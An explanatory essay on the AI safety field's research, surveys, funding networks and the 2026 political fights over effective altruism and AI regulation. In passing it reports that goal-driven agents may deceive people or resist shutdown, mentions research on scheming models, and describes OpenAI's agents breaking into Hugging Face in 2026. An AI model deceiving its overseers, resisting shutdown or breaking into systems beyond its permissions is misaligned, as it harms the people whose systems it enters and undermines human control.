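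Developers train agents to achieve goals, and an agent with a goal may find it useful to deceive people or to avoid being switched off. Bengio wants a system, Scientist AI, that has no goals in the world and only estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI could estimate the probability of serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. But anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would most probably succeed and then taking that action. The design also can't help if a company prefers to sell agents without this check.

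On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Its 25 authors included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died that March. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also asked governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically when a model reached a dangerous level of ability.

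This was a policy article and reported no new experiment. It probably helped researchers as the extinction statement had helped officials, because a doctoral student who wanted to study loss of control could now cite a leading journal instead of a blog.

In October 2024, Bengio became chair of one of the working groups on the EU's code of practice (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). The Royal Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is better known for research on present harms, were among the reviewers of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. The field had no independent conference in 2021, but in February 2025 the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held one in Paris, and a second followed in 2026.

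Public funding was small. America's National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe AI in 2023, with Open Philanthropy sharing the cost, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. But the publication Transformer reported that American federal agencies had little interest in such work, so most organisations in the field depended on private donors.

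### What the new papers are about

The number of safety papers at the main AI conferences rose sharply after 2023. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety, defined narrowly to exclude ordinary reliability, accounted for 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total. The count rose to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when it made up 6.4% of the total. Research on AI ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 over the same period but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety overtook it in 2025.

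Very few of the 2,182 safety papers deal directly with catastrophe. Nearly three quarters are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 are mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, models that scheme or deceive, or ways to control such models.

Silva concludes that the risks the field cites in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. This is slightly overstated, because each paper was counted under only one main subject, and someone may study interpretability in order to catch a deceptive model. But a professor can also publish on how to break a chatbot's safeguards without holding any view on extinction. The count therefore shows that universities adopted the field's techniques, but it is much weaker evidence of whether their researchers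 share its fears.

### Asking the researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the best-known survey of researchers' views on catastrophic AI risk. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers for it in late 2023. They invited people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and about 15% took part.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked each participant one of three questions about extinction. The first was how likely advances in AI were to one day lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Another question added "within the next 100 years" and had the same median. The remaining one asked about extinction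 caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a median twice as high. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had shown decades earlier that people often judge a specific story more probable than a general one that includes it, because the details help them imagine it. Researchers who had never worked out an estimate probably did the same here.

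Half of those who answered the general question said 5% or less, but a minority gave far higher figures, which raised the mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. A newspaper could accurately report from the same data either that the typical researcher thinks extinction unlikely or that the average estimate is about one in six.

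The results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are more worried about extinction than the average conference author.

A newer and larger survey seems to point the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers, less often than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

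O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the AI safety field. They object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as forecasters and hid how uncertain those researchers were. Grace had already defended her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, attributing much of the criticism to misunderstandings.

The two surveys conflict less than either side suggests. Few AI researchers have extinction as their main worry, but many would not rule it out. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% also leaves out related fears that the researchers coded separately, such as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% would give a total of only 12%, even if every answer was about a catastrophe and none fell under two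 headings.

Researchers' expectations about the technology explain some of the disagreement. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, about half of the sample, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Knowledge of the arguments may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and staying switched on. Safety researchers can take this as a sign that sceptics have not considered the case, but sceptics can answer that people seldom learn the vocabulary of a theory they find implausible. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

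All these researchers answered the surveys before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### An outside study of the field's culture

Social scientists began to study the safety researchers themselves. Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, published an ethnography of the field in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They examined its epistemic culture, meaning the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed said in episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink* that they started in 2022 with the projects that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was paying for.

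Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four ways the community makes and spreads its ideas. Web forums and careers advice bring people in and give them a shared reading list. Forecasting turns guesses about future AI into numbers that others can quote. Research papers often appear on the forums without peer review, and their writers build quickly on one another's work. Prize competitions pay people to work on problems the community has chosen. The researchers argue that these activities reinforce one another, so the group's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge become hard to separate. Members then take both into companies, universities and government.

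On this account, insularity does not require bad faith. A student might read on a forum that AGI is near, see a forecast by the forum's members that supports this, and win a prize from a donor who reads the same forum. These would seem to be three separate confirmations, but they would come from people who had all influenced one another. Ahmed told Overthink that the field had also built its own think tanks and polling organisations. She did not think this distorted such institutions, because the field's members were using them as "they have been designed to be used".

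The study probably made the field look more uniform than it was, because it started from a list of grants from one effective altruist donor. Such a list is likely to turn up effective altruists and miss, for example, an engineer who makes aircraft software more reliable. The study also appeared in a special issue on ideology and power in AI. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. This argument reflects the outlook of the issue's editors, but it is not evidence against the study's findings.

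The people described in the paper hardly replied. When someone posted the abstract on one of the community's forums, a reader complained that its main point was hard to find, and the short discussion that followed was about formatting. Elsewhere in the field, some people have defended its habits on grounds of speed, and others have made much the same criticism as the paper.

### Measuring the distance between safety and ethics

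Ahmed's study concerned one community, but in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers were. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used lists of keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed papers that used only safety keywords as pure safety, those that used only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

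Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category, a figure they almost never reached when they shuffled the labels at random. Contact between the fields also depended on very few people, as 5% of the papers provided over 85% of the connections. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a category to 90.7%.

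Safety and ethics researchers do mostly publish separately, but it is less clear what this shows. Researchers in any two specialisms mostly write with their own colleagues, and the study compares safety and ethics with random networks rather than with another pair of fields, such as computer vision and robotics. Silva observes that its "safety" group also includes work on robustness and explainability by people who may never have thought about extinction. The study counted 51% of repeat authors as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both lists, but fewer researchers share a project than share some vocabulary.

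### Which harms deserve attention?

Ethics researchers start from people whom AI has already hurt. Police have arrested the wrong person after a faulty face match, and an algorithm used in American hospitals referred too few Black patients for extra care. These harms have known victims and causes. Money, talent and political attention are limited, so if they go first to a danger that may never arrive, the people being harmed now, who are often people society has neglected before, have to wait.

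Silva and co-author Serena Oduro add that someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Most companies' safety frameworks require them to act when a model could help make a weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape control. Few set any limit on how much worse a model may treat Black users, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities.

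Some of this follows from the study's definitions, which normally classify work on bias as ethics. Another finding does not depend on those definitions. Several papers show that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, wrongly penalise speakers of African American English. The papers describe this as an ethical problem, so a safety technique can harm people without the harm being counted as a safety failure.

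Silva and Oduro also rely on work by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics movement. The origins of a field's ideas may help to explain which harms it overlooks, but they can't show whether a machine could escape control.

Safety researchers reply that scale matters. Max Tegmark said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter", and Hinton called superhuman AI a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination. In this form, the argument persuades only people who already think extinction reasonably likely. A better version is that safety research has to come before there is any evidence from the real world. Researchers discovered biased algorithms by auditing systems already in use, and developers could then correct them, but that method fails if the first serious accident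 leaves no chance to correct the system. This is one reason under 1% of safety papers draw on deployed systems, which ethics researchers regard as a weakness.

Safety researchers can also cite Silva's figures to support their own case. Over six years, conferences accepted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination and 28 on the most extreme dangers. Whatever newspapers and summits were discussing, research on extinction was not displacing research on discrimination in computer science. Some engineers add that a demand for "justice" is difficult to translate into a change in how a model works.

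The dispute depends largely on whether safety and ethics work compete. In the Zurich experiments, reading alarming headlines did not make people less worried about present harms. The number of ethics papers also nearly quadrupled while safety research grew. In government, however, Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit, much as ethics researchers had feared, although ministers made that choice.

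### What should "AI safety" mean?

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think most safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Their argument is about what the term ought to mean, given what people use it for. The boundaries of a field affect what students read, who gets grants and whom governments consult. Under this broad definition, a funder could not exclude a project on bias or one on bioweapons because of its label, and would have to compare them on their merits.

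Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of 383 papers. The largest group of papers dealt with "noise and outliers", such as a classifier that fails on blurred pictures. They see AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, and fear that equating the field with existential risk drives away researchers who don't believe in that risk, misleads the public, and makes sceptics resist even ordinary precautions. But they searched for papers containing words such as "robust", which engineers use constantly, and left out the forums where much of the work on existential risk appears. Their review shows that much ordinary safety research exists, but not what share of the field it makes up.

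A loose term can be politically useful. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different groups can work on together without agreeing what it is. Biden's executive order brought civil rights and biosecurity under one heading in this way. The drawback, Wang notes, is that a model could satisfy California's SB 1047 and still fail the standard in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, or the reverse.

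A broad definition also makes it harder to see which kinds of work are being funded. A company could double its spending on "AI safety" by hiring people to stop its chatbot from swearing, and spend nothing more on preventing loss of control. The kinds of work also need different evidence. An average error rate is very useful for judging a hiring tool, but of little use for judging a system whose single worst failure could be irreversible. Comparing projects on their merits does not end the disagreement, because a person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will rank them differently from one who puts it near zero. Under a broad definition, they would at least have to argue about that probability rather than about who belongs in the field.

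### Research outside peer review

That argument needs evidence both sides trust, but much of the work on extreme risks still appears without formal review, partly for practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewing is also unpaid, and some overworked reviewers pass the job to ChatGPT. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and that they didn't know how to write conference papers.

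The drawback is that outsiders can't easily correct mistakes. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering known methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming AI to the attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' signs. The group wants better experiments because it thinks scheming is a serious risk.

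In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of conduct in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He argues that alignment researchers need stricter standards than their colleagues because they have to show that something will not happen, even when a model may be hiding it. In a pilot, he checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, since one person coded only ten papers, and Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

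His eight principles include independent verification and an open account of what remains uncertain. He also proposes four levels of disclosure, so that researchers could withhold a dangerous detail or a trade secret from the public and still show it to a qualified checker.

Sending more papers to conferences would not meet this standard. Reviewers rarely repeat a paper's experiments, so a wrong result can pass peer review. A forum post whose results a rival group has reproduced may be more reliable than a conference paper that nobody has tested. However, a university team can try to reproduce results on the most capable models only if the company that owns the model gives it access.

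## Staff and money from the older communities, and the political attack on them

Outside groups offer qualified advisers to Senate offices that want help with AI, and pay the advisers' salaries. From 2022, donors from the older safety communities funded such advisers in Washington, along with think tanks that wrote policy papers. People with ties to effective altruism also advised the British government, but reporters followed the money more closely in Washington, and the movement's opponents eventually used the reporters' findings to attack it politically.

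### How the Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, a former researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Joan Gass, a former managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy says the institute aims to build a pipeline of public servants who understand new technology. Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

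Applicants to Horizon need to know a technology well, through a job, research, courses or private study, but they don't need policy experience. The criteria it advertises on effective altruism's main website cover attitude, ability and knowledge, not opinions. It has also advertised on a rationalist forum, under the title *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, and by 2026 the careers pages of ordinary universities such as Binghamton and Rutgers carried its notices.

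Next year's Horizon fellows train part-time and online from January to March in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting specialists (Horizon 2026). In April and May they look for a host office. The fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and each office decides whether to take them. They then work full-time at their host office for one or two years.

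Horizon pays its fellows' salaries and benefits, while the host "fully" supervises and directs their work. A fellow on a Senate committee works on whatever the committee's staff assign, which is usually AI or biotechnology because that is what most fellows know. Horizon also gives career grants of up to $50,000, but it won't fund work at non-profits that American law allows to lobby without limit.

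More than 80 fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service had taken up full-time posts by early 2026, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Hosts have included the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, committees in both houses of Congress, and CSET. Horizon says all its alumni have gone on to policy jobs, public service or graduate study.

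Under this arrangement, Horizon has little control over a fellow's daily work but a lot over who becomes a fellow. A senator's aide decides which experts to phone and which warnings to include in a one-page summary. An aide who learned about AI on LessWrong will probably choose differently from one who learned about it by auditing police software, even without instructions from a donor.

### The think tanks

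The same donors paid for organisations where fellows could work and papers they could cite. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy grew out of Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group, in 2023. The Center for AI Policy, founded that year, lobbied Congress to require licences for the most advanced models, and the AI Policy Institute commissioned polls on whether voters wanted AI development to slow down. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a large and much older think tank that advises the armed forces, for work on AI and biological threats.

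The clearest case of influence over a particular text is RAND's role in Biden's executive order on AI. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft the order, including the requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money and then worked in Biden's White House, so officials had reasons of their own to consult him. But Open Philanthropy, which was concerned about catastrophic AI risk, had also paid for much of RAND's capacity to advise them.

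Not every group worried about catastrophic AI risk received this money. The Center for AI Policy, whose demands were among the strictest in Washington, ran out of funds and closed in 2025.

### Politico's investigation

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023) brought the fellowships to wide attention. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that some were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. Critics told him that the network was putting an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit AI companies with ties to the network.

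Open Philanthropy did have ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A foundation has a conflict of interest when it pays congressional aides who may help regulate a company that its main funder partly owns, even if everyone involved behaves honestly.

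Horizon recruited openly and published the names of its fellows, so Lazzaro (2023), writing in *Fortune*, went too far in describing the influence as covert. But a voter who phoned a senator's office would not have known that a foundation was paying the aide who discussed AI with her.

The charge about incumbents came from Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies harm from algorithms already in use. She argued that only a few rich companies could cope with a licensing regime, which "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". The New American, a hard-right magazine, quoted her when it took up Politico's findings, and made the same complaint about the movement two years before the Trump administration did.

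Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. He said Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, but only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that the foundation had a say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed fellows. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon had no policy agenda and did not select people for their belief in long-term AI risk.

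Even if both replies are true, the donor could still have had a good deal of influence. A donor that wants more attention to catastrophic risk doesn't need to choose the fellows if it can expect the programme to attract people who share its concern. But Politico documented who paid whom, and did not show that any fellow had changed a bill. Licensing also had a far more prominent advocate than any congressional fellow in Altman, who had proposed it at a televised Senate hearing five months earlier.

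Raji's argument about costs makes economic sense, but it does not fit the companies' later conduct well. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president put $25 million into defeating candidates who favoured stricter rules. They apparently did not expect regulation to entrench them. The suspicion fits Anthropic better, because it has supported some regulation.

When the older safety communities paid for congressional staff, they were also copying a respectable Washington practice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress for fifty years. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for a group of its AI fellows in the Senate.

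### Industry money and the 2026 elections

By 2025 both sides were spending far more on elections than the fellowships had cost. They spent mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million promised, and it supports light national regulation that would override state laws. It was modeled on Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to frighten Congress in 2024. Public First launched some months later to oppose Leading the Future and support stronger safeguards.

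The table gives the sums from election filings that Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's tracker of political spending, had recorded by July 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
| Raised by its super PACs | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
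| Spent on races | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Allied non-profit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

In the filings, Public First's committees seem to have spent more than twice what they raised. The most likely reason is that super PACs must report large expenditures within a day or two but donations only monthly or quarterly. The filings also leave out the non-profits. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers* later put the total at $100 million, at least $40 million of it from Anthropic. A spokesman would not name the other donors. Nobody can check these figures, which come from the group itself, against a public filing.

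*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic forbade the use of its gifts on elections. That restricts the group less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and free other donations for campaigns. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future has also hidden money, sending more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog considers a breach of disclosure rules.

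The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, their executives and investors to such groups before the election. The total includes Anthropic's money, so it covers the industry's political spending as a whole, not just its spending against regulation. The Nation (2026) reported in May that another group, Innovation Council Action, had pledged $100 million. David Sacks backs the group, which planned to grade members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

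The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The combined spending was about twice what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

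After that the industry became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. But Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. By then Brockman had dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, telling staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

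AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, less than half of what crypto super PACs spent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that in races where the two industries' money could have made a difference, most of it went to candidates who lost. Their candidates won many safe seats, which let the industries advertise a high success rate. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, note that Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September.

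By the autumn of 2026, the side that favoured stronger rules was raising sums comparable to its opponents', and much of its known money came from an AI company rather than a charitable foundation. This was therefore not a contest between a rich industry and a small movement. White told public radio, in a report carried by WYSU (2026), that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The company funding made it harder for campaigners to present regulation as a cause with no commercial interest behind it.

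### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Well before these elections, Altman's brief removal from OpenAI had persuaded much of Silicon Valley that effective altruism was a danger to business. The company's board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, five weeks after Politico's investigation, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days.

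Four of OpenAI's directors had voted to remove Sam Altman. One, Helen Toner of CSET, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and another, Tasha McCauley, had been on the board of an effective altruist charity. The board had given the public no details, so people guessed at the reason. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's early investors, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". The next January, Fortune (2024) called OpenAI and FTX effective altruism's "corporate champions" and treated their governance failures as evidence of a flaw in the movement's thinking.

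Later evidence mostly suggests that safety concerns were not the reason for Sam Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. However, OpenAI never published the full report, and the new board had an interest in a conclusion that reassured customers.

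But the people who dismissed Altman have given similar reasons. Toner said in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures, and had misled other directors in an attempt to push her out. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was not known as an effective altruist, prepared the case. In sworn testimony made public in 2025, he described a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

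Concern about AI risk was still relevant. OpenAI's founders had given its board the power to dismiss the chief executive because they thought the technology dangerous, and directors cannot supervise safety procedures if they cannot trust what they are told about them. Toner also reportedly told executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That remark follows from OpenAI's charter, which puts humanity's interests before the company's, but it horrified employees and investors who expected to become rich. None of this supports the story that Toner and McCauley were ideologues who removed Altman to stop a dangerous machine, but both lost their board seats, and people continued to associate the story with the movement.

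### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto in 2025. That October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In November, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Fortune*, he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. The $1 billion figure came from Weiss-Blatt, the writer who has also criticised the funding of AI journalism.

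The sum is plausible as a total over many years. Open Philanthropy alone had granted $330 million in the field by 2023. But most of that paid for research, training and new organisations, some of which never tried to influence anyone outside the field. Sacks also named Bankman-Fried, whose fund had collapsed three years earlier, as a source of the money. A hostile essay in the magazine Compact gives a larger figure of $1.25 billion, granted in 2025 by six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism, but grantmakers of this kind also pay for malaria nets and farm animal welfare.

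Sacks's account of public opinion leaves out what most people say about AI. They worry about their jobs, their electricity bills and what their children see online, and effective altruist donors never prioritised any of these concerns. In the 2026 election, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballots, and no one has shown that a think tank concerned with rogue superintelligence influenced the results.

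Sacks had his own interests as a technology investor, though that doesn't make his charge false. He had stepped back from daily work in the White House by June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but his phrase remained in use.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Much of the administration's hostility came from a contract dispute. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might control.

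Hegseth described the dispute as ideological, accusing Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Nolan and Forlini). A defence secretary can reasonably object to a supplier that wants a veto over lawful military operations, but Anthropic's two conditions had little to do with effective altruism. Civil liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance for decades, and many military officers want a human to decide when a weapon fires.

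In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

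When Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, the Pentagon was already treating him as an opponent and labelling his ideas effective altruism. Within three days, the account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had publicly called Amodei a liar. He now told Fox News that the calls for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology" that he found "pretty dystopian" (Scribner). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

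The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that an outside political adviser to Trump had written it. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The last phrase alludes to effective altruists who argue that farmed shrimp may suffer. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, and lists Amodei among the people who built the movement's network.

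Effective altruism began with philosophers in Oxford, not with Amodei. The memo is more accurate about personal connections. *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and Daniela Amodei's husband used to run the movement's largest foundation. But the memo's writer seems to have chosen its themes to make conservatives dislike the people who warn about AI, since the moral status of shrimp has no bearing on whether an AI agent can escape from a test.

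The movement's makeup made it easy to attack. In a 2024 survey of its members that Nolan and Forlini cite, 70% leaned left, 69% were male, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Nolan and Forlini suggest that the attacks may have backfired, citing Politico's finding that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI. But that poll was already under way when the attacks began.

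The left also criticised the movement. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) agreed with Trump that it was objectionable and thought AI doom the least of its excesses. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it as a justification for hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Effective altruists had become a small group that both parties could attack with little risk, even while members of both parties were writing bills on the danger the group had warned about.

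### Was there a coordinated campaign?

Wang (2026) makes the most detailed case for a conspiracy in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published on 29 October by the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded. Wang argues that effective altruists planned in advance to win public support for a slowdown, and used the Hugging Face break-in, the petition by AI company employees and Coxon's resignation to do it.

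Some of this is documented. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and the employees' petition appeared a week later. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to the petition's website. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks. One of Encode's funders is also one of the movement's donors.

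Other links are much weaker. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022 and Hedley joined Longview in 2024. He connects Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to the movement through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder is best known for advocating faster technological progress. Adler had also worked on safety at OpenAI for years, which seems enough to explain his concern about OpenAI's agents. Wang also says that two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July had taken donations from Anthropic, but American companies may not give directly to federal candidates. The totals he cites combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. One of the two congressmen, Ted Lieu, had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

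Links of this kind are easy to find whether or not anyone is conspiring. Before 2023 the field had only hundreds of people, and effective altruism supplied much of its money and training. Almost anyone who had worked in it for long will have an old forum account or a former employer that received a grant from Moskovitz. To show a hidden plan, Wang would need evidence that shared backgrounds do not explain, such as messages in which the organisers agreed to conceal their role.

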